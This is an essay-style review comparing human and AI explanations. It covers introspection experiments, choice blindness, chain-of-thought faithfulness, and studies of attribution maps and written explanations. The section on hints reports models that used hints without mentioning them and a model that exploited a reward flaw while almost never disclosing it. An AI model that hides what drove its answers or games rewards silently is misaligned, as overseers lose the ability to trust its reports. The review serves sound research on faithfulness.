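An experiment that compares human and machine explanations can easily measure the effect of some other difference between them, such as length. A language model may write 300 words where a doctor writes 20, and volunteers in the study by Shu and colleagues tended to prefer an explanation that was much longer than the alternative. Researchers can set the same word limit for both kinds of explanation. Lukassen and colleagues, for instance, limited theirs to six bullet points and 200 words.

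Fluency matters for similar reasons. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were. People relied more on the AI when they got explanations, but their decisions were no more accurate on average. Fewer people did better than the AI alone when they read the persuasive versions. To control for fluency, an editor could rewrite human and machine explanations in the same style. The people who wrote the human explanations could then check that the meaning hadn't changed, but someone else would have to check the language model's.

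Correctness is harder to equalise, because both the answer and the explanation can be wrong. If the experts are right in 95 per cent of the cases and the machine in 80 per cent, readers may do better with the experts just because their answers are more often right. Cohen and colleagues avoided this on the LSAT questions by showing every group the same AI answers. Equalising the correctness of the explanations is more questionable. If experts often give unclear or mistaken explanations, using only their good ones would hide part of what the experiment should measure. It would be better to test a random sample of explanations from each source and then compare the correct ones separately.

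A fair comparison requires equal effort in writing the human and machine explanations, and equal effort in reading them. A specialist who quickly writes a sentence between patients will probably lose to a machine that a research team has spent weeks tuning, though a hospital might want to know the result of that comparison. If the question is how well people can explain, the specialists need time, payment and a chance to revise. Reading time also matters, because people may check an explanation only when checking seems worth the effort. SmarterArticles describes experiments with 731 people solving mazes, in which the difficulty of the task and of the explanation, and the money at stake, all affected how much they over-relied on an AI.

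The comparison should also be blinded, so that readers don't know whether a person or a machine wrote each explanation, because some readers favour any explanation labelled as an expert's. They may still guess from the style, so researchers should ask for their guesses and check whether these affect the results. But blinding removes information about the author that readers normally use. A radiologist who knows that a colleague is excellent with nodules and careless with fractures will trust his explanations of nodules more, and a blinded experiment can't show how much that knowledge helps her.

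## Whether people and AI models can say what drove their decisions

A colleague can faithfully explain his diagnosis to a radiologist only if he knows what led him to it. Most people assume they know what led to their own decisions. Psychologists have tested this assumption by secretly influencing people's choices and then asking them for their reasons, and AI researchers now test language models in much the same way.

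### Reasons people give for their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known of these tests. In a supposed consumer survey, researchers asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

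In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which could bring a particular answer to mind later. "Ocean–moon", for example, might make a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of such answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect, but this agreement had little to do with who was affected. For some answers, no students reported an influence, and for one, more than twice as many reported an influence as had probably been influenced.

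Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, as an outsider would. A study of judgments about a job applicant supports this. Women read versions of the applicant's file that differed in five respects, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. They rated her and then said how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgments. For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports matched the real effects almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.94), but so did the outsiders' guesses (0.98). For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the women's reports had little relation to the real effects (−0.31 to 0.14), and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate.

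If this theory is right, even experts who explain their decisions correctly may have no special self-knowledge. In earlier research, clinical psychologists were at least partly right about how they weighed test scores, as were stockbrokers about company figures. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that they were reciting rules they had learned in training. To test this, they suggest asking a stockbroker how he weighed each factor and how another stockbroker would weigh it. If the second answer predicts his decisions as well as the first, his account of himself shows no special self-knowledge. The radiologist's colleague may likewise be reciting the textbook. If so, he would be right about his reasons whenever he happened to follow it.

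Critics have found many faults with these experiments. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) call the review of earlier research selective and argue that participants may have been responding to what they thought the researchers wanted. Nisbett and Wilson admit they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Psychologists who reanalysed the job-application study concluded that the women did have some access to their reasons.

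Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, doubt that position caused the shoppers' choices. The shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and switched their preference to each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. They would then choose the rightmost pair most often, but a shopper who denied choosing it for its position would be telling the truth.

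*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on more philosophical grounds that the stocking experiment tested whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. The experiment may therefore not be evidence against introspection, but that doesn't help the radiologist much, because she is asking about the causes.

### Defending a choice they didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual gives a reason that couldn't be true. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reason for the choice. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph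 the participant hadn't chosen.

Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even when the researchers took into account everything participants said afterwards. They explained the faces they hadn't chosen with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the ones they had. Some gave reasons that fitted only the wrong face, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others mentioned a feature of their original choice, such as a smile, though the face in front of them wasn't smiling.

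Later studies have found similar effects, but detection rates vary. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people in Singapore did the task on a computer and pointed out 17 per cent of the swaps immediately. By the end, after a general question about problems with the task, three-quarters had reported at least one. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants detected 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces and 18 per cent between sad ones. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people report more swaps when the experimenter seems unreliable, so politeness or trust may explain some of the unreported swaps.

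*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that many people notice when their choices are swapped. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of their choices. They mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. Participants identified 83 per cent of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils also widened more at swapped photographs than at their real choices, even when they said nothing. Many had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

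A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, gave a less clear result. Participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. They may have noticed more at the time, since strangers' faces are hard to remember and their pupils widened in this experiment too. But the experiment doesn't establish how much of the original effect with faces was a real failure to notice.

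These results weaken the case that people are ignorant of their own choices, but they are less reassuring about the reasons people give. Of the ten people in the first experiment who never mentioned a swap, eight said they had explained the picture in front of them as if they had chosen it. They knew it wasn't their choice and gave a plausible reason anyway, and a listener would have had no way to tell that they were doing this.

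### When people report their reasons accurately

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave people a better chance to report accurately what drove their choices. Across five studies with 1,144 participants, some people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted each person's actual choices.

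The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were only slightly lower when these participants were excluded. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, such as whether they had used a shortcut that ignored most attributes.

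Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices. People therefore passed a test close to the one Nisbett and Wilson had proposed for self-knowledge.

The task probably explains much of the difference from the stocking experiment. The attributes were already named and all in view, and participants had to weigh them deliberately. A doctor choosing a treatment from a list of test results is in a similar position. But a radiologist who sees at a glance that something is wrong with a scan has to work out what she was responding to before she can say how much it mattered.

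### Explaining a skill learned from examples

Hegdé and Bart (2018), in *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom*, created experts of this kind in the laboratory. They used "digital embryos", computer-generated grey shapes that look vaguely biological, and divided them into two categories, P and Q. The categories differed subtly across the whole shape, and people who hadn't learned them could only guess.

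The researchers never told participants what distinguished the categories. On each trial, participants saw one example of P, one of Q and a third shape between them, decided which category the third belonged to, and then learned the right answer. They continued until they correctly classified about 80 per cent of the shapes in three consecutive sets of 40. This took an average of 19 sets over about 16 days. Radiologists also learn partly this way, by seeing many scans with known diagnoses.

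The new experts then classified more shapes and wrote an explanation of each decision, as long as they liked. Hegdé and Bart told them that a good explanation would let a newcomer get the answer right without any other help. The experts also rated each of their explanations from 0 to 100 for how fully it accounted for the decision. These are some of the explanations, with the results for untrained readers who used them:

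| Explanation | Expert's decision | Expert's rating of the explanation | Readers' decisions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Triangle at the end of the neck vein is shadowy for Q" | Right | 52 | 78% |
| P's shading on the right side is not very sharp or dark | Right | 100 | 70% |
| The shadow on the right of the neck is dark for P and light for Q | Right | 98 | 59% |
| P has a light, straight "nerve tail" | Right | 93 | 0% |
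| "P is smooth, dark and curvy" | Wrong | 84 | 0% |
| The shading is mild and more like P than Q | Wrong | 99 | 2.5% |

Explanations that named a particular region tended to help most, probably because readers knew where to look and could compare the same spot on all three shapes. The description "smooth, dark and curvy" could apply to almost any part of any of them. But the remark about the nerve tail named a part and still failed completely.

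Readers' scores also depend partly on how good the expert was at the task, as well as on how clear the explanation was. A reader who followed a clear explanation of a wrong decision would get the answer wrong too. Three of the five ineffective explanations that Hegdé and Bart print, including the last two in the table, are for wrong decisions.

The experts' ratings of their own explanations didn't predict how much those explanations would help. The expert who wrote about the triangle rated that explanation only 52, but it was one of the best. Readers couldn't predict this either. They usually understood the wording, but they were no more likely to think an explanation accounted for the decision when they found it easy to understand.

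Overall, four untrained readers did no better than guessing without explanations and modestly better with them. They did better still when they saw only the expert's decision, and adding the explanation to the decision did not help further. They apparently trusted the expert. When Hegdé and Bart told them that the same decisions and explanations came from novices, the readers again did no better than guessing. They also rated the same explanation higher when they believed an expert had written it.

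Readers did make some use of the explanations. When the researchers secretly shuffled the decisions so that they no longer matched the explanations, performance fell but remained better than guessing, which suggests that readers were checking the explanations against the shapes. Three readers who later learned the task also came to rate the experts' explanations higher. An explanation that means little to an outsider may thus be useful to a colleague. However, the trained readers did so well on their own that the experiment couldn't show whether the explanations helped them.

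The size of these effects is very uncertain because there were so few readers. The shapes were also unfamiliar and had no established vocabulary, so some experts may have recognized them without being able to describe them. Radiologists have words such as "spiculated" and, unlike these experts, they can answer questions.

Even the helpful explanations may not have been faithful, since nobody tested whether the experts had actually used shading on the neck. Hegdé and Bart warn that asking experts to name a region could make explanations less faithful. An expert who judges by the overall shape would have to name a region that had little to do with her decision, which would make her explanation easier to use but misleading.

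### Steps that surgeons leave out

Experts can also leave out much of what they know about a skill they did learn from instruction. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills* (2014), Sullivan, Yates and colleagues, including the educational psychologist Richard Clark, filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to let a patient breathe. They compared what the surgeons said with a list of 46 steps, drawn up with the help of three other surgeons.

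On average, the surgeons omitted 71 per cent of the items of clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13 per cent of the time. The usual explanation is that practice makes these steps automatic, so surgeons no longer have to think about them.

The researchers recovered some of the missing steps through cognitive task analysis, a structured interview in which the interviewer goes back over the procedure and asks what the expert does, decides and looks for at each point. The surgeons described 44 per cent of the steps before this prompting and 66 per cent with it. Because a single expert still left out about a third of the steps, the researchers combined several experts' accounts to make their list.

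An omission is easier to fix than an invented reason. The right question may bring out a missing step, but if someone is guessing at his own reasons, more questions may only produce more guesses. Another surgeon might know what to ask to find the missing step, though a trainee often doesn't.

### Hints that models don't mention

AI researchers can plant an influence much as Nisbett and Wilson did. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice exam questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a particular answer. One kind of hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another placed it in hidden data attached to the question. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should include that influence.

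Models sometimes change their answers at random, so the researchers corrected for this. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. After seeing a hint, it switches to the hinted answer on 50 questions and to one of the two options that were neither its original answer nor the hinted one on 10. Those 10 switches average five per option, so about five of the 50 switches to the hinted answer were probably random too, which leaves about 45 caused by the hint. If 15 chains of thought mention using the hint, the corrected rate is 15 out of 45, or 33 per cent.

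Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The rates were lower on harder questions and for hints that a model arguably shouldn't use, such as an answer described as coming from unauthorised access to a system. Claude's chains of thought averaged about 2,060 tokens when they left out the hint and about 1,440 when they mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. A reader could easily assume that a long chain of thought was complete.

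The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a deliberate flaw that let it earn rewards for wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six versions of the experiment, it mentioned this in fewer than 2 per cent of its chains of thought.

These studies can't show whether people or models are more faithful in general, because that would require giving both the same questions and the same hints. The students who memorised word pairs almost never mentioned them without prompting, which is less often than either model mentioned its hints. But the students were explaining a word that had come to mind, while the models were writing out their reasoning on exam questions.

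A model can use a hint without mentioning it in writing, because copying an answer doesn't take several steps of reasoning. When a model has to work through a problem in text to solve it, the text is more likely to include what drove the answer. This safeguard may be weakening, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

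An explanation that leaves out one influence on a decision can still reveal others. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence of this, finding that models' explanations made their answers easier to predict. A chain of thought might show a radiologist that a system pays attention to a nodule's edge, but not that a line in the referral letter also influenced its answer.

### Whether models can report their internal states

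Researchers can examine a model's internal workings as well as what it writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features computed the approximate size of the answer, another computed its last digit, 5, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned from human writing how people explain addition, and its answer was a plausible account of how someone might have done it. Nisbett and Wilson suspected stockbrokers of something very similar.

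Models do better in some other tests. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used a task similar to the one with homes and films. They trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or holidays according to random weights. The model could then report the weights with some accuracy, although it had never been told them and could not have read them elsewhere. Practice at reporting made it more accurate, even about choices that the practice hadn't covered.

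Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can detect a change to their own internal activity. He recorded a model's activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1, which did best, detected and correctly named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. It almost never reported an injected thought when there wasn't one, so its successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses.

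One of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. He put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for that word to the model's earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. So the model seems to have used some information about its earlier state rather than only inventing a likely story. The experiment also shows that a false internal record can lead the model to a false explanation.

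These abilities are narrow and unreliable. Detecting an injected concept also falls far short of reporting which features of a scan led to a diagnosis. For now, both models' and people's accounts of themselves are hypotheses that someone has to check.

### Checking a person and checking a model

Suppose a radiologist is reviewing a chest scan, and the referral letter says "suspected cancer". Her colleague and an AI system have both read the letter. Both call a nodule on the scan malignant and cite its spiky edge as the reason. She wonders whether the letter influenced them.

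With the system, she can delete the phrase and run the same scan again. If the verdict changes, the explanation left out something important. She may need to run each version several times, because some systems vary their answers at random. An engineer with access to the model could also look for the internal features that respond to the letter, or suppress them and see whether the verdict changes. This takes time and skill, and finding a feature doesn't show what it does. Rerunning the scan is simpler, and the result doesn't depend on what the system writes about itself.

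She can't do this with her colleague, because he has already read the letter and will remember the scan. A hospital could give similar scans to many radiologists, some with the phrase and some without, as Nisbett and Wilson did with their word pairs. That would show whether such letters influence radiologists on average, but not whether this one influenced him. The hospital would learn more by following Morris and colleagues and having him read 100 scans that vary in size, edge and referral letter. It could then compare the weight he says he gives each factor with the weight that best fits his verdicts, though even this would only show how he usually decides.

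She can hold him to his reason the next time he reads a scan, and Peters thinks this kind of pressure makes people more consistent. Such pressure doesn't affect the AI system, but she can test its consistency this afternoon on a hundred old scans.

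## Experiments with highlighted images and short texts

In the most direct comparisons of human and machine explanations, researchers have people and AI systems explain the same photographs or short passages, then test how well each explanation helps someone else. Nearly all the people in these experiments were lay readers, and some tests used another neural network as the reader. The image networks mostly date from the mid-2010s and the main text model from 2018, so a current system could score much better or worse. The findings about human explainers are probably more applicable today.

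### Recognising a picture from a few pieces

Researchers can compare a person's attribution map with a network's by hiding most of a picture and showing only the regions that each map ranks highest. If a viewer quickly recognises the picture from those regions, the map has picked out informative parts. Both maps have to reveal the same amount of the picture, since revealing more would give one an unfair advantage.

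This method tests how informative the highlighted regions are, not whether the map is faithful. If a network relies on the letter printed on an X-ray film, a faithful map would reveal little besides that letter, and nobody could diagnose a disease from it.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, used this test on 300 photographs of familiar things such as kimonos, go-karts and boathouses. They divided each photograph into 50 irregular pieces that roughly followed the outlines of objects. For each photograph, five workers on a crowdsourcing site saw the whole image with its label and clicked the pieces that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important. The researchers combined the workers' choices into one ranking. SHAP, a program that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output, ranked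 the same pieces for three networks.

Another 309 workers then tried to name the object as the pieces appeared one at a time. They could guess up to three times after each new piece, and they earned a small bonus for needing the fewest pieces. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the pictures into easy and difficult by how hard these workers found them.

| Who or what chose the order | Average pieces needed, easy pictures | Average pieces needed, difficult pictures | Pictures recognised within five pieces | Pictures recognised in all |
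|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.6 | 14.6 | 33 | 217 |
| Inception-ResNet | 8.7 | 14.3 | 62 | 222 |
| Inception | 10.7 | 15.5 | 21 | 236 |
| VGG | 13.1 | 15.8 | 16 | 244 |

Inception-ResNet's order was the only network order that let workers recognise pictures from fewer pieces than the human order did. The difference was clear for easy pictures but could be due to chance for difficult ones. However, workers recognised fewer pictures with the human order than with any of the three networks' orders. On easy pictures, they also took longer with the human order, about two minutes compared with about a minute and a half for each network's order.

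Zhang and colleagues think the human order often failed because it left out context. For a picture of women in kimonos, people chose pieces of the kimonos, while the networks also picked out faces and hands. A patch of patterned cloth could be a curtain, but next to a face it is probably clothing. But context didn't always help. For a boathouse, the networks tended to choose sky, river and grass, and readers did better with the human choices, which mostly showed the building.

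The researchers had encouraged the first group of workers to include context but had not asked them to help another person guess. These workers could see the whole photograph and its label, so they may not have noticed how little a piece of cloth would mean to someone who couldn't. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that different instructions might have changed the result. They also suggest that people may rely on context more than they realise. If so, the workers misreported what influenced them, like the shoppers who chose between identical stockings.

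The experiment also couldn't show whether the networks' maps would help anyone spot a mistake, an important use of explanations, because all three networks had classified every photograph correctly.

### Recording where people look

Rong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification*, tracked people's eyes instead of asking them to click, and found that human maps did better than machine maps. The 25 participants had no special knowledge of birds. They studied photographs of two similar species, such as a barn swallow and a tree swallow, for as long as they liked. They then saw another bird for three seconds and decided which of the two species it was. For each of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, the researchers combined five participants' gaze during those three seconds into a map of where people had looked.

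To compare these maps with those from a trained network, they kept only the 5 per cent of pixels each map ranked highest, blanked out the rest and trained new networks on the resulting images. The network trained on human gaze identified 81 per cent of the birds, compared with around 70 per cent for networks trained on the machine maps. The advantage shrank as more of the picture became visible. The average score across all the amounts tested was 0.716 for gaze and 0.706 for Grad-CAM.

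The participants probably did well because they had just compared the two species and knew what to look for. In one photograph, they looked mostly at white feathers on a black wing, while the original network relied most on the bird's yellow head. This is good evidence that novices can find a distinguishing detail after a direct comparison. But no person tried to identify a bird from the maps, and a network that trains on thousands of masked pictures might learn to use fragments that would mean nothing to a person.

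Rong and colleagues also used gaze recordings of a radiologist reading 1,083 chest X-rays. Adding the gaze data made a network about four percentage points more accurate at telling pneumonia, heart failure and healthy chests apart. The radiologist's gaze therefore contained information useful for diagnosis, though a colleague might not be able to tell from the map what that information was.

### Lighthouses, dining rooms and deserts

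It is hard to tell why the two studies disagree, because they used different pictures, readers and ways of making human maps. Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, varied all of these within one project. They took 60 photographs, 20 each of objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). For each photograph, they made four versions that showed only 5 per cent of the picture.

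Two versions came from an earlier study in which 25 people looked at the parts of each photograph that mattered for classifying it and outlined the most relevant area. The other two came from Grad-CAM and from XRAI, a program that scores individual pixels, divides the picture into regions with clear edges and ranks the regions by their scores.

In the first experiment, 24 people saw a word such as "desert", then one of the masked pictures, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. When they didn't match, the word could come from any other category. This made the task too easy, because someone who saw a dark square might not recognise a computer screen but would still know it wasn't a desert. The second experiment, with 24 new people, fixed this by always taking the mismatched word from a similar category, such as "wheat field" for a picture of a desert. In the third, 32 people from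 the first two experiments rated how well each masked picture showed its category.

Finally, the researchers gave the same masked pictures to the network that Grad-CAM and XRAI had explained. They counted how often the right category was among the network's five most likely answers out of 365 possible categories. The table combines these results with the errors and response times from the second experiment and the ratings from the third.

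| Picture | Who or what chose the visible area | People's errors | People's response time | People's rating (1 to 10) | Right category in the network's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Eye movements | 4.0% | 0.90 s | 9.4 | 35% |
| Object | Drawings | 4.2% | 0.83 s | 9.7 | 80% |
| Object | Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 1.06 s | 6.7 | 30% |
| Object | XRAI | 7.5% | 0.95 s | 8.6 | 50% |
| Indoor scene | Eye movements | 6.2% | 1.03 s | 7.0 | 0% |
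| Indoor scene | Drawings | 9.0% | 1.00 s | 6.8 | 0% |
| Indoor scene | Grad-CAM | 6.0% | 0.98 s | 7.2 | 0% |
| Indoor scene | XRAI | 16.2% | 1.29 s | 4.5 | 0% |
| Landscape | Eye movements | 12.9% | 1.01 s | 7.2 | 5% |
| Landscape | Drawings | 10.4% | 0.95 s | 7.0 | 15% |
| Landscape | Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 1.00 s | 7.0 | 15% |
| Landscape | XRAI | 19.4% | 1.09 s | 5.7 | 0% |

People did better overall with areas that other people had chosen, but how much better depended on the program and the picture. Grad-CAM did badly on objects because it often showed the bottom of a lighthouse or windmill and hid the more distinctive top. On indoor scenes it matched the human maps, for example by showing the dishes on a dining table. XRAI was much better than Grad-CAM on objects, but in indoor scenes it tended to pick things like chair seats, table legs and windows, which could belong to almost any room.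 Both programs were explaining the same network's decisions about the same pictures, so a bad map may come from the explanation program rather than the network.

The ratings largely matched people's performance, perhaps because the raters saw the correct label and had just done the task themselves. Such a match is less common in experiments on AI advice.

The network's results differed from people's. It recognised far more objects from the drawings than from the maps meant to explain its own decisions. It did poorly with eye movements, although people found them about as easy as the drawings. Müller and colleagues suspect that the scattered blobs of a gaze map interfered with the network's recognition, whereas people could ignore them. When the researchers revealed more of each picture, XRAI gave the network the best results for indoor scenes once about a quarter of the picture was visible,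 although people had struggled most with XRAI's smaller areas. These differences make it risky to conclude from an experiment like Rong and colleagues' that people would find the same maps helpful.

Müller and colleagues also offer a likely reason why their human maps beat the machine maps when Zhang and colleagues' often didn't. The gaze and drawings of Müller's participants covered much of the surrounding scene, whereas clicking on pieces of a labelled object seems to have encouraged Zhang's participants to select only the object.

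Researchers still use the masking test to compare explanation programs. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants classified masked photographs. After seeing each original and its label, they chose the map that gave the clearest explanation.

### Explaining answers to reading questions

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) compared highlighted words and written explanations from people and machines. The researchers used a standard set of reading questions, each with a passage of about 150 words containing the answer. In the first stage, 40 people recruited online each answered four questions and justified their answers by either highlighting words in the passage or writing an explanation.

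They wrote 82 explanations, which two researchers sorted into four groups:

| What the written explanation did | Number |
|---|---|
| Copied or paraphrased the passage | 60 |
| Clarified something or contrasted the answer with another | 6 |
| Defended a wrong answer | 9 |
| Gave an irrelevant or incomplete reason | 7 |

One of the six clarifications concerned the highest annual fee for day pupils at British public schools. The answer was £21,000, and the writer explained that the £27,000 also mentioned in the passage was for boarders. Miller thinks people usually want this kind of contrast from an explanation. Such contrasts were rare here, but the task gave people little opportunity to draw them. When the passage states the answer, pointing to the sentence may be the best explanation. It is more worrying that 16 of the 82 explanations were either poor or supported a wrong answer.

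Two programs, integrated gradients and conservative LRP, produced the machine highlights by estimating how much each word had contributed to an answer from BERT, Google's 2018 language model. These highlights were more scattered than the human ones and had little in common with them. The overlap was about 21 per cent, counting only the words that people had marked so that long unmarked stretches didn't inflate the score. To make the two kinds easier to compare, the researchers showed readers only the 15 highest-scoring words, about as many as people had highlighted on average.

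In the final stage, 136 new participants each judged whether eight answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, though participants didn't know this. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI, even when people had written them. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, or none, so each group had just 15 or 16 people. The highlights and the written explanations accompanied different questions, so their results are not directly comparable.

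| Explanation shown | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| **Questions for the highlights** | |
| None | 79.2% |
| Only the AI's answer highlighted | 71.7% |
| Human highlights | 71.9% |
| Conservative LRP | 72.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| **Questions for the written explanations** | |
| None | 72.5% |
| Sentences copied or paraphrased from the passage | 67.5% |
| Written by people | 76.7% |
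| Written by ChatGPT | 67.5% |

None of these differences in accuracy was statistically clear. With such small groups, the study could easily have missed a real benefit or harm.

The ratings differed more. Readers found human highlights clearly more helpful than either kind of machine highlight, rating them 1.2 points higher than integrated gradients on a five-point scale. But they found highlighting only the AI's answer in the passage about as helpful as human highlights. Integrated gradients also made readers slower. Pafla and colleagues speculate that its puzzling highlights made readers check the passage more carefully, which could explain why readers were most accurate with the highlights they liked least.

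Among the written explanations, readers trusted the copied sentences more than ChatGPT's explanations, but rated all three kinds about equally helpful. The human explanations in this test were not typical, because the researchers used clarifications for correct answers and misunderstandings for wrong ones, leaving out the copying that made up most of what people had written. The researchers also told ChatGPT to explain why an answer it hadn't given was correct, even when it was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how well a language model explains its own answers.

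Whether the AI was right affected how well readers judged its answers far more than the type of explanation did. Across all groups, readers accepted 95 per cent of the correct answers but caught only 52 per cent of the wrong ones. In one example, the question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The correct answer was "Khagan", but BERT answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty", and conservative LRP highlighted the nearby words "posthumously declared". A hurried reader could easily take the highlighting as support for BERT's answer, since the question was about something that happened after his death.

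Readers who trusted the AI less tended to judge more answers correctly (a correlation of −0.38). This is partly a result of the design, because distrust helps when half the answers are wrong. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, readers who accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as in the experiment would have judged about 90 per cent correctly, no better than if they had accepted every answer. More distrustful readers would probably have done worse.

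Pafla and colleagues also describe "explanation confirmation bias", in which readers like an explanation because it matches what they expected. They noticed it in themselves when testing the machine highlights. They were pleased when the highlights marked the words they would have marked, and frustrated when they didn't.

### The kind of reason a person gives

Some kinds of human explanation may protect readers against an AI's mistakes better than others. Morrison and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making* (2023). They collected explanations from people, identified the strategies used, and measured how these affected other people's decisions about images. According to Pafla and colleagues, causal explanations could reduce over-reliance on the AI and improve accuracy, but they could also justify a wrong answer. This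 partly supports Miller's view that causes make better explanations than probabilities or lists of factors.

Participants' comments in that experiment also suggest confirmation bias. Explanations reassured people who already agreed with them, whether or not they were right. So even a helpful strategy may work best on readers who haven't yet made up their minds, whereas a specialist reading a second opinion usually has.

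### Human explanations as training data

AI researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of written explanations from people, mostly to train language models, and often treat them as the standard for a model's explanations. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023) checked five of these collections by measuring how much they helped two older language models, T5 and BART, answer questions.

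Their score adds together two changes in accuracy. One is the gain when a model both trains and takes its test with explanations, compared with doing both without them. The other is the change when a model that has trained without explanations suddenly gets them in the test. These are the results for T5:

| Collection | Task | Average length in tokens | Accuracy without explanations | With explanations in the test only | With explanations in training and test | Score |
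|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | Common-sense questions | 64 | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% | 0.59 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | Common-sense questions | 9 | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% | 0.20 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | Common-sense questions | 16 | 69.5% | 64.5% | 87.8% | 0.13 |
| e-SNLI | How two sentences relate | 16 | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% | −0.16 |
| ComVE | Which sentence defies common sense | 10 | 88.0% | 52.7% | 94.9% | −0.28 |

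ECQA and CoS-E v1.11 show how much human explanations can vary even when the questions come from the same source. ECQA's writers argued for the right answer and against each wrong one, while CoS-E's explanations averaged only nine tokens. Earlier studies also found that people preferred ECQA's explanations and considered CoS-E's noisy.

The scores are less informative about how useful the explanations would be to a person. An explanation that goes through every option may give away the answer, which would explain why T5 got almost everything right with ECQA. The negative scores may also reflect the models' weaknesses. Many of the explanations in e-SNLI and ComVE use negation, and Yao and colleagues suspect that this confused models that hadn't been trained on them. Most people would easily understand that a sentence is absurd because elephants don't fit in fridges. Yao and colleagues caution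 that a higher score may not mean that people would consider the explanations better.

Still, the collections differ so much that it is hard to defend any one of them as the standard for machines. A model trained to imitate CoS-E would write very short explanations that many readers find poor.

### Newer comparisons with language models

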